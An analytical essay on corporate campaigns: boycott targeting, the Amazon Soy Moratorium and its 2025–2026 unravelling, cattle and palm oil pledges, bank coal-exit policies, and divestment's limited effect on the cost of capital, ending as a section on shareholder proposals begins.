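The evidence appears to conflict on whether to target one company or several. King found that companies were less likely to concede when a boycott had several targets, while the Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship reports that companies were more likely to agree to a request when a group had targeted several of them.

Both findings can be right. Naming more companies reduces the disadvantage against competitors that each would face by agreeing. But it also divides the attention of shoppers and reporters, so each company expects less harm. King studied only boycotts, which depend heavily on attention. The Boston College summary covers requests more generally, so the disadvantage against competitors may have mattered more.

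In the earlier example, the company refused because complying would cost it $45 million, including $25 million in profit lost to rivals, while refusing would cost $42 million, including $40 million of expected harm. If the group also boycotts all the company's rivals, the profit lost to them falls to $10 million, but the expected harm falls to $25 million because each company gets less attention. Complying then costs $30 million and refusing $27 million, so the company still refuses. If the group instead makes the same demand of every company but boycotts only this one, complying costs $30 million and refusing $42 million, so the company concedes.

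That result depends on the company believing that its rivals will be next, so the group should publish the demand to the whole industry and say how it will choose its next target. None of these studies tests the combination directly, so the case for it rests on two separate findings and the theory that reconciles them.

### A leader or a laggard

"Leader" can mean the company with the best-known brand or the one with the best practices. King's findings on admired companies concern the first kind. When campaigners decide whether to target the second kind, they are choosing between a company that can meet the demand cheaply and one that does most of the harm.

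A group that wants frequent wins will choose companies with good practices, but those wins may achieve little. Suppose a leader discharges 10 tonnes of waste a year, a laggard discharges 100 tonnes, and the demand would halve either company's discharge. If the leader has a 60 per cent chance of conceding, the expected reduction is 3 tonnes (0.6 × 5). If the laggard has a 15 per cent chance, the expected reduction is 7.5 tonnes (0.15 × 50). The campaign against the laggard would be expected to achieve more than twice as much, even though it will probably fail. This assumes that both companies would keep their promises. If the laggard carried out only a third of its pledge, its expected reduction would fall to 2.5 tonnes, less than the leader's.

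An early win over a leader can still be useful because it shows that the change is practical and gives the group a record of success. But it probably won't move the laggards, since the worst performers in Amer and Bonardi's study didn't respond to attacks on their rivals. The group will eventually have to campaign against the laggards directly. A reasonable order is to start with a company that can agree, cite its agreement when others claim the change is impossible, and then target the worst performers.

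### A dated act or a general aim

A company can answer a vague demand with a statement. In 1990 the group Christian Leadership for Responsible Television boycotted Burger King for sponsoring programmes it considered violent, sexual and anti-Christian. Two months later, the company bought newspaper advertisements declaring its support for "traditional American values on television", but nobody could have checked whether it was keeping to that.

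In the 2001 boycott of Toyota, Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition objected to an advertisement that showed a black man with the company's logo in gold on his tooth. Toyota withdrew the advertisement, as the coalition demanded, and announced that it would increase its spending with minority businesses by 35 per cent, a figure that outsiders could at least ask about later. The eight promotions at Disney were similarly easy to count.

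These are only anecdotes, and King did not record how specific each demand was, so we can't tell from his figures whether precise demands win more often. They may even win less often, because a general aim is easier to agree to when the company can decide later how much to do. The stronger argument for precise demands is that it's possible to check whether the company followed through.

Some evidence suggests that companies act on specific requests. *The Real Effects of Environmental Activist Investing* (Naaraayanan, Sachdeva and Sharma, 2026) examined pollution, broken down by chemical and plant, at companies that environmentally minded investors had targeted. After the targeting, emissions from production fell and the air near the plants improved. An earlier version of the paper found that companies responded to the investors' specific demands and cut emissions by adding pollution controls,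 without changing how much they produced. These investors were shareholders, who have rights that boycotters lack, so customers might get a weaker response.

A checkable demand specifies the act, the date, the part of the business it covers and the evidence the company must publish. For example, a campaign against tannery waste could demand that by the end of 2028 a shoe brand buy all its leather from tanneries whose discharge an independent laboratory has tested, and publish their names and test results every year. People could then tell if the brand had done nothing, which would be harder if the campaign had only demanded that it "stop supporting pollution". Even the specific demand wouldn't prevent leakage, in which the harm moves to companies that the pledge doesn't cover. To address that, the campaign would have to demand that the brand help its existing suppliers install waste treatment,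 which costs more and makes refusal more likely.

A group that can't win its full demand may do better to ask first for information. King argues that a social responsibility report can change a company from inside. He says in Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* that these reports often run to 200 or 300 pages and include detailed figures on the issues activists care about. To produce one, a company has to hire people who understand the subject, some of them former activists, and these employees come to care whether the company does the job properly. The figures also give campaigners a baseline for their next demand. But a company can publish a long report without changing its practices, so the group should decide in advance which figures it wants and what it will ask for once it has them.

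## Pressing through corporate buyers: logging, soy and palm oil

When a logger or a farmer does the harm, campaigners often press the company that buys the wood or the crop, as the Rainforest Action Network did with Boise Cascade's customers. The buyer has a brand to protect and usually has less to lose by agreeing. If a retailer gets 2 per cent of its wood from old-growth forest and replacing it costs 5 per cent more, the switch adds 0.1 per cent to the retailer's wood bill (0.02 × 0.05), while the same wood might provide half the logger's income.

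The approach works best where thousands of producers sell to a few buyers, because one agreement then changes the terms for farms that no group could campaign against individually. At least one company in the chain must have a brand the public knows. The buyer must also be able to trace its supplies, or it can't keep its promise and nobody can check whether it has. Pledges on Brazilian soy did more good than pledges on cattle, probably mainly because soy was fairly easy to trace and cattle were not.

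### Home Depot and certified wood

The Rainforest Action Network began its campaign against Home Depot in 1997. Activists picketed stores and used the intercoms inside to tell customers which aisles stocked rainforest wood. In August 1999 the company promised to stop selling wood from endangered forests by the end of 2002 and to favor certified wood.

Certification helped because a retailer can't inspect the forests it buys from. The Forest Stewardship Council, which environmental groups, timber businesses and representatives of forest communities founded in 1993, sets standards for managing forests. Independent auditors check forests against them, and the companies that handle the wood keep records that link a labelled plank to a certified source. Forest owners had little reason to pay for an audit before large retailers asked for the label, and Home Depot's promise gave them one. The promise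 also made the choice of label more important to timber companies, many of which preferred their industry's own Sustainable Forestry Initiative.

The pledge's effect on forests is harder to determine. Its "preference" set no quantity, and a logger that lost Home Depot's orders could sell to builders who didn't ask where the wood came from. Certification also spread fastest in temperate and northern forests, where many owners could pass an audit without changing much, and more slowly in the tropics, where deforestation was worse.

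### The Amazon Soy Moratorium

In May 2006 Greenpeace published a report linking three American commodity traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to millions of hectares of deforestation in the Amazon. Few shoppers bought anything under those names, but Greenpeace had also traced the soy to feed for chickens that McDonald's sold in Europe, and McDonald's and European retailers pressed the traders. That July, two Brazilian trade associations announced that their members would stop buying soy from newly cleared land for two years. The members handled about 90 per cent of the soy grown in the Amazon. They kept renewing the agreement, which became known as the Amazon Soy Moratorium, and in 2016 they extended it indefinitely.

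Under the moratorium's final rule, traders would not buy or finance soy grown on Amazon land cleared after July 2008. The original cutoff was July 2006, but the parties later moved it to match Brazil's Forest Code, the law on clearing private land. The rule was stricter than the code, which lets landowners in the Amazon clear up to 20 per cent of their property. Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026) also point out in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* that landowners who break the code can often come back into compliance later, whereas land cleared after the cutoff could never qualify under the moratorium.

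A working group of traders, campaigners and government agencies ran the monitoring. Each year it mapped the soy fields in municipalities that grew a substantial amount, usually more than 5,000 hectares. It compared new fields with the government's satellite record of deforestation, used a public registry of rural properties to identify who was responsible, and sent people to visit some of the farms. It then gave the traders a list of farms in violation, which they had to check before buying. Independent auditors reviewed the traders' supplier lists annually, according to NewsNation's *Brazil soy industry's exit from moratorium on using Amazon land*. Because the traders all used the same list, none had to build its own system, and a farmer whom one trader rejected had few other buyers.

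### How much forest the moratorium saved

The best-known figures come from *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues, 2015), which examined what soy replaced as it expanded. In the two years before the moratorium, nearly 30 per cent of soy expansion in the Amazon replaced forest. By 2014 the share was about 1 per cent, although the soy area had grown by 1.3 million hectares. In the Cerrado, the neighbouring savanna, which the moratorium didn't cover, 11 to 23 per cent of each year's expansion still replaced native vegetation.

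These figures show that farmers largely stopped planting soy on freshly cleared rainforest, but not how much of the change the moratorium caused, because the government was strengthening enforcement at the same time. They also count only direct conversion. If a soy farmer buys a pasture and the rancher clears forest to replace it, the figures don't attribute that clearing to soy.

The same paper found that in the state of Mato Grosso, at least 627 soy properties had cleared forest illegally during the moratorium, but traders had excluded only 115 for breaking its rule. Farmers therefore seem to have taken the traders' threat more seriously than the law. However, the moratorium applied only to the part of a farm that grew soy, so a farmer could clear forest elsewhere on the property and keep selling to the traders.

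*Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020) used the moratorium's boundaries to separate its effect from other influences. The moratorium covered only soy, and only in the Amazon rainforest as ecologists define it. Many government measures instead applied to the Legal Amazon, a larger administrative region that includes part of the Cerrado. If the moratorium worked, deforestation should have fallen most on land inside the rainforest region that was suitable for soy.

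They tested this with satellite data from 2002 to 2016 on 279,360 points of forest, using a method called triple differences:

effect = (change on Amazon soy land − change on Cerrado soy land) − (change on other Amazon land − change on other Cerrado land)

Each "change" is the deforestation rate after 2006 minus the rate before. The first bracket removes whatever affected soy land in both regions, such as a fall in soy prices. The second removes whatever affected the Amazon as a whole, such as tougher policing there. On land suitable for soy, the annual rate fell by 0.70 percentage points more in the Amazon than in the Cerrado. On other land it fell by 0.13 points more, which leaves a difference of 0.57. The full model, which estimates everything together, gives an effect of 0.66 points a year, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 0.34 to 0.98.

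Heilmayr and colleagues estimate that the soy moratorium reduced clearing of the Amazon's soy-suitable forest by 35 ± 16 per cent in the decade after 2006, saving 18,000 ± 9,000 square kilometres. People cleared about 1.1 per cent of this forest each year, and the estimate implies that they would have cleared nearly 1.8 per cent without the moratorium. The effect is large for a voluntary pledge, but it accounts for only about a quarter of the fall in deforestation on such land since 2002.

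If something else discouraged clearing after 2006, but only on soy land in the Amazon, the estimate of the moratorium's effect would include that factor's effect too, and more data would not fix this. Heilmayr and colleagues checked several other possible causes, including a federal blacklist of municipalities and limits on farm credit, and the result held. Deforestation rates in the compared areas had also moved in parallel before 2006.

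The moratorium had a detectable effect only where someone could catch violators. It made no detectable difference on land that the working group didn't monitor and couldn't match to a registered property. Where the land was both monitored and registered, the deforestation rate fell by 1.5 percentage points. Registration without the moratorium produced no significant decline. The pledge therefore depended on satellite maps and a land registry that the government had built.

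### Where the clearing went instead

Leakage from a forest pledge is hard to measure because it can spread over a whole country, or several, in amounts too small to notice in any one place.

Heilmayr and colleagues looked for displaced clearing just outside the moratorium's boundary. Soy-suitable land in the nearby Cerrado didn't lose vegetation faster than similar land farther away, and they found no significant increase in clearing for pasture in the Amazon. In *Agricultural Displacement and Deforestation Leakage in the Brazilian Legal Amazon*, Moffette and Gibbs found that the moratorium pushed soy into the less regulated Cerrado, but mainly onto existing pasture. Trase warns in *Indirect land-use change deforestation linked to soy threatens prospects for sustainable intensification* that soy planted on pasture can still cause deforestation by displacing cattle.

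A test at the boundary misses leakage caused by price changes. When traders refuse soy from new Amazon land, the restricted supply raises prices, which gives farmers everywhere slightly more reason to clear land. Villoria, Garrett and colleagues (2022), in *Leakage does not fully offset soy supply-chain efforts to reduce deforestation*, estimate that leakage within Brazil cancels 43 to 50 per cent of the deforestation that soy pledges avoid. Less than 3 per cent leaks abroad, because the displaced production goes to existing farmland in the United States. If the domestic rate applied to the moratorium's 18,000 square kilometres, the net saving would be 9,000 to 10,000. This is only a rough guide, since the estimate covers proposed policies as well as existing ones, but it is a better basis for judging such a campaign than the gross figure or the assumption that leakage cancels everything.

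Soy from cleared land can also reach the committed traders through middlemen. According to *Addressing indirect sourcing in zero deforestation commodity supply chains*, a 2022 paper, only 45 per cent of traders wrote the moratorium's terms into their contracts with indirect suppliers. In 2018 farmers were growing soy on 882 square kilometres of land cleared after the cut-off date. This was 4.8 per cent of the deforestation in the monitored area, so the gap hadn't yet undone the agreement.

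### Why cattle pledges did less

From 2009, large meat-packers made similar promises about Amazon cattle, also under pressure from Greenpeace. The ranches that sold directly to them reduced deforestation. But total deforestation hardly changed, according to the same 2022 paper.

Soy is easier to monitor than cattle because soy fields stay in place and are visible by satellite. A calf may be born on one ranch, grow on a second and go to slaughter from a third, and the meat-packers checked only the last. A rancher who had cleared forest could therefore sell young animals to one who hadn't, which campaigners call cattle laundering. Moffette and Gibbs also found that the cattle agreements, unlike the soy one, pushed deforestation into neighbouring areas.

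The cattle pledges would have looked successful to a campaigner who checked only the companies' direct suppliers. Before demanding a pledge from a buyer, a group needs to know how many times the product changes hands and whether anyone can trace it beyond the buyer's direct supplier. If nobody can, the group may do better to demand traceability first.

### Palm oil and "no deforestation, no peat, no exploitation"

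Campaigners against palm oil started with consumer brands. In 2010 Greenpeace released a video in which an office worker opens a KitKat and bites into an orangutan's finger. Within about two months Nestlé, which makes KitKat, had promised to remove deforestation from its supply chain. But Nestlé bought only a small part of the world's palm oil, and growers could sell to others. Wilmar, a Singapore company that few shoppers could name, was a more important target because it traded more than a third of the world's supply. After pressure from campaigners and its own customers, Wilmar adopted a policy of "no deforestation, no peat, no exploitation" in December 2013, and other large traders soon followed.

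The policy bars growers from clearing forests rich in carbon or wildlife and from draining and planting peatland, which releases large amounts of carbon. It also bars them from abusing workers or taking communities' land without consent. It covers a trader's outside suppliers as well as its own plantations. But a mill may buy fruit from hundreds of smallholders, and once it has pressed the fruit, nobody can separate the oil by farm.

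*Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia's palm oil sector*, a paper published in July 2026, found high compliance with these pledges but no additionality, meaning no reduction in deforestation beyond what would have happened anyway. A company that pledges to clear no forest and clears none has complied, but its pledge has changed nothing if similar companies without pledges also clear none. Indonesia had stopped issuing new permits for primary forest and peat in 2011, and palm oil prices fell in the following years, so growers had other reasons to clear less.

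The paper nonetheless advises companies to keep their commitments and campaigners to keep up the pressure. This advice has some basis, because a comparison between companies with and without a pledge can't detect an effect that reached both. That could happen if, for example, growers expected every large trader to refuse their oil eventually. But a group can't claim such an effect just because its opponents can't rule it out. Current evidence that the Soy Moratorium saved forest is much stronger than the evidence for the palm oil policies it helped inspire.

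### How the moratorium came apart

Soy growers had always objected that the moratorium punished them for legal clearing. In 2024 Mato Grosso, the country's largest soy-growing state, passed a law to withdraw tax benefits from companies that joined agreements restricting the expansion of farming. Those benefits were worth $308 million a year, according to ABC News' *Brazilian state law overturns soy moratorium that helped curb Amazon deforestation*. That is roughly $6 per tonne of soy the state grew in 2025, a significant sum in a business with thin margins.

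The second attack came from CADE, Brazil's competition authority. Growers' associations and congressional committees had complained that the moratorium was a collective boycott by buyers. In August 2025 CADE's investigators opened a case against two trade associations and about 30 companies, and ordered them to suspend the agreement or pay a daily fine of 250,000 reais. A court blocked the order within days, according to *Soy Moratorium* (2026), an account by the Brazilian law firm Lefosse. In November Supreme Court judge Flávio Dino halted this and every other case about the moratorium until the full court could rule.

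The tax law did more damage. A court order had kept it from taking effect, but the order lapsed on December 31, 2025. On January 5 Abiove, the association of soy processors and traders, announced that it was leaving the moratorium. Two people with direct knowledge had already told Reuters, in *Soy Trading Firms To Abandon Amazon Protection Pact In Brazil*, that traders planned to leave to keep their tax benefits. A second association, of grain exporters, was still taking part then, according to Brasil 247's *Processadoras de soja deixam acordo sobre desmatamento na Amazônia* (2026), but most traders soon ended their commitments. Greenpeace pointed out that no law had required them to leave and that they had given up the pledge to keep a tax break.

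On August 12, 2026, the Supreme Court held that the moratorium was constitutional and ordered an end to the cases against it, but it also held that states may deny tax benefits to companies that take part. TNOnline's *STF valida leis que punem signatárias da moratória da soja* reports that only the court's president, Edson Fachin, voted to strike down the state laws. CADE dismissed its case in September without deciding whether the agreement had harmed competition, and on October 7 it rejected the growers' last appeal.

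Traders are therefore free to revive the moratorium, but states can financially penalize them for doing so. According to AP's *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (2026), Abiove welcomed the ruling but referred to the agreement in the past tense. Rondônia, Tocantins and Maranhão have laws like Mato Grosso's, and in July two more states were considering similar ones.

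Rausch and colleagues project that the end of the moratorium will cause an extra 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over ten years, with a margin of error of 0.67 million. Some of them work for Greenpeace and WWF, which helped run the moratorium and supported it in court, and the projection assumes that its future effect would have resembled its earlier one. Growers reply that deforestation is falling. Bouças (2026), in *End of soy moratorium could add 1.4m hectares to Amazon deforestation*, quotes their association's figure of a 37.5 per cent drop in deforestation alerts between August 2025 and May 2026. The projection compares deforestation with what it would have been under the moratorium, so a drop in alerts doesn't refute it. Most traders had also been out of the moratorium for only a few months, so it is too early to judge the projection.

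### When a pledge depends on a few companies acting together

Because the soy trade was concentrated in a few companies, Greenpeace needed to persuade only those traders to win the moratorium. That concentration also made the moratorium easy to attack. The state of Mato Grosso could push traders to leave just by making membership expensive, without banning anything or winning an argument about forests.

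Staying in the moratorium also becomes more expensive as other traders leave. Suppose ten equal traders could share $300 million a year in tax benefits by leaving, so each gives up $30 million by staying. While all ten stay, none can use that money to outbid the others. Once some leave, they can offer farmers a better price, and the remaining traders lose business as well as the tax benefits. Members had faced little competitive disadvantage because the moratorium included nearly every buyer, but this protection disappeared as soon as a few large traders wanted to leave.

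Acting together also exposed the traders to competition law. An agreement among most of an industry's buyers to refuse a product looks like a cartel even when its purpose is to protect a forest. Rausch and colleagues found no systematic difference between the prices farmers received inside and outside the area the traders' agreement covered, which is evidence against price-fixing. One Supreme Court judge, Dias Toffoli, still considered the agreement a cartel, but he thought CADE should decide. The ruling protects this agreement in Brazil, but companies elsewhere can learn little from it about their own risk.

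Each trader could instead make its own promise, which would reduce the legal risk but lose much of the benefit. Some traders would drop out, and farmers with newly cleared land would sell to them. A trader could also sell deforestation-free soy to Europe, where a delayed EU law will require it, and sell the rest to buyers who don't ask about deforestation. A WWF analyst who worked on the projection told Superinteressante, in *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia*, that the EU takes about 15 per cent of Brazil's soy. China is the largest foreign customer, so a campaign aimed at European brands now affects a smaller share of the trade.

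Rausch and colleagues suggest that the environment ministry could publish a list of properties with no deforestation since 2008, as a 2023 decree already allows. Any buyer could consult the list without making an agreement with its rivals. The list would replace the working group's monitoring, but traders would still need a reason to use it, and a state might still penalise those that did. Mato Grosso's growers have set up a system to collect evidence against companies that keep applying the moratorium's rule, so that they can report those companies to the state.

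Campaigners might have made the agreement more durable by getting buyers to pay farmers who kept forest they could legally clear. Growers complained that they got no compensation for losing that right. Their losses seem to have been small, since existing soy farms in the Amazon could still legally clear only about 60,000 hectares, less than 1 per cent of the soy area. Compensating them might therefore have been cheap. The payments wouldn't have satisfied land speculators, who gain from clearing forest whether or not they grow soy, but might have left them with fewer allies among farmers.

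## Pressing through banks, insurers and divestment

A coal mine seldom sells to a company with a famous brand, so campaigners have little to gain by pressing its buyers. But the mining company needs loans to dig the mine and insurance to run it, and campaigners can ask banks and insurers to refuse. They can also ask investors to divest, which means selling their shares. A bank's refusal keeps money from the company unless another lender provides it. When a pension fund sells its shares, however, another investor buys them, and the sale takes no money from the company. It can hurt the company only by lowering its share price, which makes raising new money more expensive, or by damaging its public standing.

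### The campaign against Citigroup

In April 2000 the Rainforest Action Network wrote to Citigroup about its financing of the destruction of old-growth forests. *Anatomy of a Corporate Campaign* (Baron and Yurday, 2004) describes Citigroup as the world's largest project finance bank at the time. Project finance is lending for a single project, such as a mine, dam or pipeline, which the borrower repays from the project's income. The network wanted Citigroup, and eventually all lenders, to stop financing destructive projects in endangered ecosystems.

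Citigroup's mining and logging clients were unlikely to object to such loans, but the bank also had millions of credit-card customers. A Rainforest Action Network staff member told The Dominion (2004) that they saw a weakness in Citigroup's wish to be the world's best-known consumer bank. Students cut up their cards. More than 60 American colleges joined a week of protest in February 2002, according to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *Rainforest Action Network defends forests, climate against Citigroup, 2000-2004*. Two years into the campaign, however, the network was still meeting Citigroup staff with little authority.

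The campaign gained ground in the summer of 2002, when Citigroup was already facing criticism over the conduct of its star analyst, Jack Grubman, and over its dealings with Enron, the energy company that had collapsed in an accounting scandal. Baron and Yurday report that by the spring of 2003 activists were canvassing the hometown of Citigroup's chief executive, Sandy Weill. In April the network began running television advertisements in which film stars urged customers to destroy their cards. About a week later the network suspended the campaign for talks, and in early 2004 Citigroup announced a new environmental policy. The scandals make it hard to say how much the campaign achieved by itself, but the timing fits King's finding that companies concede more readily after their reputation has fallen.

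### The Equator Principles

During the campaign, Citigroup also helped draft the Equator Principles, shared environmental standards for project finance. According to Foreign Policy In Focus' *Green Finance Campaign Bags Citigroup*, Citigroup and 17 other banks committed to applying the environmental policies of the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector arm. Under the principles, a bank sorts projects by risk. The borrower for a high-risk project must assess the likely damage and agree in the loan contract to a plan for limiting it.

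When banks share standards, a strict bank loses less business to its competitors. But the principles set conditions for loans without ruling out any type of project, and they originally covered only project finance. Citigroup's own policy went further on logging, indigenous land and climate change.

In March 2005 the Rainforest Action Network's *Citigroup Commended For Enforcing Environmental Policy* (2005) praised the bank for requiring Rimbunan Hijau, a Malaysian logging company, to get independent certification. By 2011 the network was complaining that Citigroup had not kept its promise.

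### What a coal policy has to cover

From about 2014, campaigners concentrated on coal, which produces more carbon dioxide than any other fuel and needs a lot of borrowed money. Green and Vallee (2024), in *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies*, found that 82 banks had issued 126 policy statements on coal by 2021. They scored each policy by the share of possible coal financings it banned, using the same list for every bank. The Japanese bank MUFG, whose policy excluded only new coal power plants and mountaintop-removal mines, scored 0.14. Barclays scored 0.93 because it also planned to drop companies that earned more than a set share of revenue from coal, and to lower that share over time.

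A bank policy that restricts only project finance leaves a large gap, because the bank can still make a general loan to a mining company, which can spend the money on a mine. JPMorgan Chase's former policy excluded finance for Arctic oil and gas projects, but ShareAction's *Director Voting Research Note JPMorgan Chase* (2026) points out that the policy never ruled out general loans to the companies developing them.

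Weak bank policies may change nothing. Haushalter, Henry and Iliev (2023) studied banks that had promised to limit lending for mountaintop-removal mining in the United States and found no meaningful change in average lending or in mining. Larger banks and those under media pressure were more likely to cut their loans, which suggests that campaigners should keep watching a bank after it makes a promise.

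### Whether other lenders filled the gap

Banks might leave coal because their coal clients are already shrinking, in which case a fall in lending wouldn't be evidence that their policies worked. To get around this, Green and Vallee measured how exposed each coal company was to the policies through banks it had used between 2009 and 2013, before the policies existed:

exposure = sum over banks of (bank's share of the company's earlier financing × strength of the bank's policy)

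If a company had raised 60 per cent of its money through a bank whose policy now scores 0.9, and the rest through a bank with no policy, its exposure is 0.54 (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0). Green and Vallee then compared how borrowing changed at more and less exposed companies, allowing for country and company size. Their data cover 486 companies that produce about three-quarters of the world's coal.

Companies whose exposure was one standard deviation higher borrowed about 20 per cent less a year. The effect was stronger for small companies and those that depended heavily on coal. Green and Vallee found no sign that companies replaced the money by going to new banks or issuing shares. Companies may have borrowed more from existing lenders that had no coal policy, but the data were too imprecise to tell. In 2020 the finance chief of Whitehaven Coal, an Australian miner, called its banking relationships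 strong. By 2023 he was saying it was "increasingly difficult being a coal producer to attract external funding".

The policies also seem to have affected power plants. After 2015, a plant whose owner had one standard deviation more exposure to the policies was 41 per cent more likely to close in a given year. The 2024 working paper estimated that the policies had avoided a gigaton of emissions from coal plants, without subtracting emissions from the power that replaced those plants. The published version of *Measurement and Effects of Bank Exit Policies* gives 0.62 gigatons, less than 2 per cent of the world's annual energy emissions.

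Even that may be too high. The method compares exposed companies with less exposed ones, so it would still show a success if a less exposed company mined the coal that an exposed one gave up. World coal production kept growing over the period.

Coal was a favourable case for bank pressure because the banks that adopted policies had previously provided 60 per cent of the industry's debt. When the US Department of Justice pressed a smaller group of banks to drop certain businesses in Operation Choke Point, those businesses fully replaced the lost credit, according to research cited by Green and Vallee. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Challenge of Credit Substitution* (2026) argues that differences between countries' rules also encourage companies to borrow where the rules are looser. Bank pressure is weaker still against companies that can fund expansion from profits or private investors, as the leading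 AI developers have largely done.

Insurers can sometimes hinder a project more than banks can. Lenders usually require insurance on a large project, so a company that can't get cover may not get a loan either. Most policies also come up for renewal every year, so an insurer can drop a mine that is already running, whereas a bank can't easily take back a loan. But a rich enough owner can do without either. After many banks and insurers ruled out supporting its Carmichael coal mine in Australia, the Indian conglomerate Adani used its own money to build the mine and opened it in 2021, at a fraction of the size first planned.

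### The end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

In 2021 banks set up the Net-Zero Banking Alliance, a UN-backed group that had more than 140 members at its peak. Members promised to cut the emissions they financed to net zero by 2050. American conservatives called it collusion, although it didn't require members to stop financing fossil fuels. In November 2024 a group of state attorneys general sued the large asset managers BlackRock and State Street, citing their membership of similar coalitions as evidence that they had conspired against coal. The largest American banks left the alliance soon after Donald Trump's election that month, according to TriplePundit's *As the Net-Zero Banking Alliance Fades Into History, Biodiversity Takes Center Stage*. The big Canadian banks left in January 2025, and HSBC, UBS and Barclays followed that summer. In October the remaining members voted to close the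 alliance.

Some banks then dropped their own policies too. That same month, JPMorgan Chase replaced its exclusions for coal and Arctic oil and gas with case-by-case reviews, and Goldman Sachs made a similar change. TPI Centre's *State of the Banking Transition 2026*, a London School of Economics review of 36 large banks, found that none had set a new 2030 target in 2026 and that some had cancelled their commitments.

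But some banks kept their policies after leaving the alliance. Citigroup was among the first to leave, yet ShareAction's comparison shows that it still refuses to finance new coal power plants and Arctic drilling projects. Of the 65 banks that campaign groups track, 44 still had a coal policy in 2025, down from 46 a year earlier, according to Banking Dive. European banks have kept their climate policies most consistently, partly because EU rules require them to disclose the emissions they finance, as Asianet Newsable's *Major Banks Scale Back Climate Pledges* explains.

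Banks' lending has changed faster than their policies. The Rainforest Action Network's *Global banks financed fossil fuels with $8.7 trillion since the Paris Agreement* (2026) reports that financing for the expansion of coal mining rose 77 per cent in 2025, to $84 billion. These are campaigners' figures, and a single year can be unusual. They don't contradict Green and Vallee, whose data end in 2021, but they suggest that the effect can fade when banks no longer expect to be penalised for lending. Acting together had protected the banks, as it had the soy traders, but it also made them easier to attack.

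### How little divestment changes the cost of capital

A company's cost of capital is the return that investors require for funding it. When some investors sell its shares, the price must fall enough to attract buyers. At a lower price, the same profits give a buyer a higher return, so the company must also offer a higher return to raise new money. Projects that would earn less than that are no longer worth doing.

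Berk and van Binsbergen (2021), in *The Impact of Impact Investing*, argue that this effect is tiny. It depends on how much money avoids the shares, how much of the market they make up, and how closely their returns follow those of other shares. If the targeted shares are about as volatile as the market, a simplified version of the argument gives:

rise in cost of capital ≈ P × s/(1 − s) × d × (1 − ρ²)

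P is the extra return investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds, and s is the fraction of investors' money that avoids the targeted companies. Those companies make up a fraction d of the market, and ρ is the correlation between their returns and those of other shares. If ρ is close to 1, the targeted shares are nearly interchangeable with the rest, so other investors need only a slight discount to hold more of them.

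Berk and van Binsbergen put s at under 2 per cent and d at about a quarter. With s at 2 per cent, and illustrative values of 6 per cent for P and 0.93 for ρ, the cost of capital rises by about 0.004 percentage points. Their own estimate, in a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025), is 0.0044 percentage points, or $44,000 a year on a billion-dollar investment. With the same illustrative values, about 83 per cent of all money would have to avoid the shares before the cost rose by a full percentage point.

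The estimate of ethical investment, s, is open to dispute, but it would have to be wrong by a very large factor to change the conclusion. In an interview with Stanford Graduate School of Business, *Why Divestment Doesn't Hurt "Dirty" Companies*, Berk said that even with a trade group's much higher figure, the cost of capital rose by only 8 basis points. Some researchers find a larger effect in market data. Luo and Balvers, in *Social Screens and Systematic Investor Boycott Risk*, conclude that investors demand extra return for the risk that others will boycott a share. A bank is harder to replace than a shareholder because it knows its borrower, and a new lender would have to learn about the company from scratch. This helps explain how banks' coal policies could matter when divestment didn't.

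### What happened in South Africa

Campaigners often cite the boycott of apartheid South Africa as proof that divestment works. Teoh, Welch and Wazzan (1999), in *The Effect of Socially Activist Investment Policies on the Financial Markets*, tested the boycott's financial effect by examining share prices around political events in 1985 and 1986. They found that pressure from legislators and shareholders had little discernible effect on companies with South African operations or on South Africa's own markets. They suggest that the boycott mostly moved shares and operations from socially responsible owners to indifferent ones.

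Lenders had a more visible effect. In July 1985 Chase Manhattan stopped renewing its short-term loans to South African borrowers. Other banks followed, and by September the government had frozen repayments on much of its foreign debt. Activists had spent years pressing banks to leave, but the country was also in a state of emergency, so the banks had commercial reasons to want their money back.

### When more expensive capital increases pollution

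Raising a polluter's financing costs can backfire. Hartzmark and Shue (2026) found in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing* that companies with high emissions polluted more when their financing costs rose, while companies with low emissions barely changed when theirs fell. A likely reason is that cleaner equipment costs money now and pays off slowly, so a company short of cash keeps running the old plant.

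Investors who reward percentage cuts make this worse. A company that emits 10 tonnes and halves its emissions eliminates 5 tonnes, while a company that emits 1,000 tonnes eliminates 10 by cutting 1 per cent. The first company ranks higher on percentage cuts, although the second has cut twice as many tonnes.

This objection matters little for divestment if Berk and van Binsbergen are right, because a rise of 0.44 basis points is too small to do harm or good. It matters more for bank lending, which affects how much companies can borrow. Green and Vallee nevertheless found that emissions fell at plants whose owners were more exposed. Coal may be an exception, since the main way to clean up a coal plant is to run it less or close it. A steelworks or a cement plant can cut emissions by investing in new equipment, so a campaign against its lenders should ask them to keep financing that investment.

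### Whether stigma is the real aim

Many divestment campaigners accept that selling shares won't cut off a company's funding. A student activist told the Daily Bruin (2014) that divestment was a political tool, not an economic one. On this view, a university or church that sells its shares marks the company as disreputable, which makes it easier for politicians to regulate the company or refuse its donations. The seller also gives up its vote at the company's annual meeting, so the stigma has to achieve more than the seller could have achieved as a shareholder.

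South Africa offers some support for this. By 1987 more than 50 American cities and counties had banned purchases from companies that did business there. Los Angeles kept Fluor, an engineering company, from bidding on a multi-million-dollar construction contract, and Xerox reportedly lost sales to local governments. In 1986 Congress passed sanctions over President Reagan's veto. Those decisions took business away from companies, which the sale of shares had not done. But campaigners were also lobbying, marching and getting arrested outside the South African embassy, and nobody has separated divestment's contribution from the rest. Welch, one of the three economists who studied the boycott, doubts that even the sanctions had any economic effect.

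Stigma also depends on who is in power. Publicity can make a bank's coal loans embarrassing in one place and its refusal to lend a political liability in another, as American banks discovered after 2024. A group that divests for political effect should therefore decide beforehand which law, contract or appointment it hopes to influence, because the share price is almost no guide to whether it has succeeded.

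## Pressing through shareholder proposals and votes

Investors who keep their shares can put a proposal to a shareholder vote or try to replace the directors. In the United States, anyone with a few thousand dollars of stock can submit a proposal at the company's expense, but the Securities and Exchange Commission began withdrawing from this system in November 2025 and has since proposed to end it.

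### How a proposal reaches the ballot

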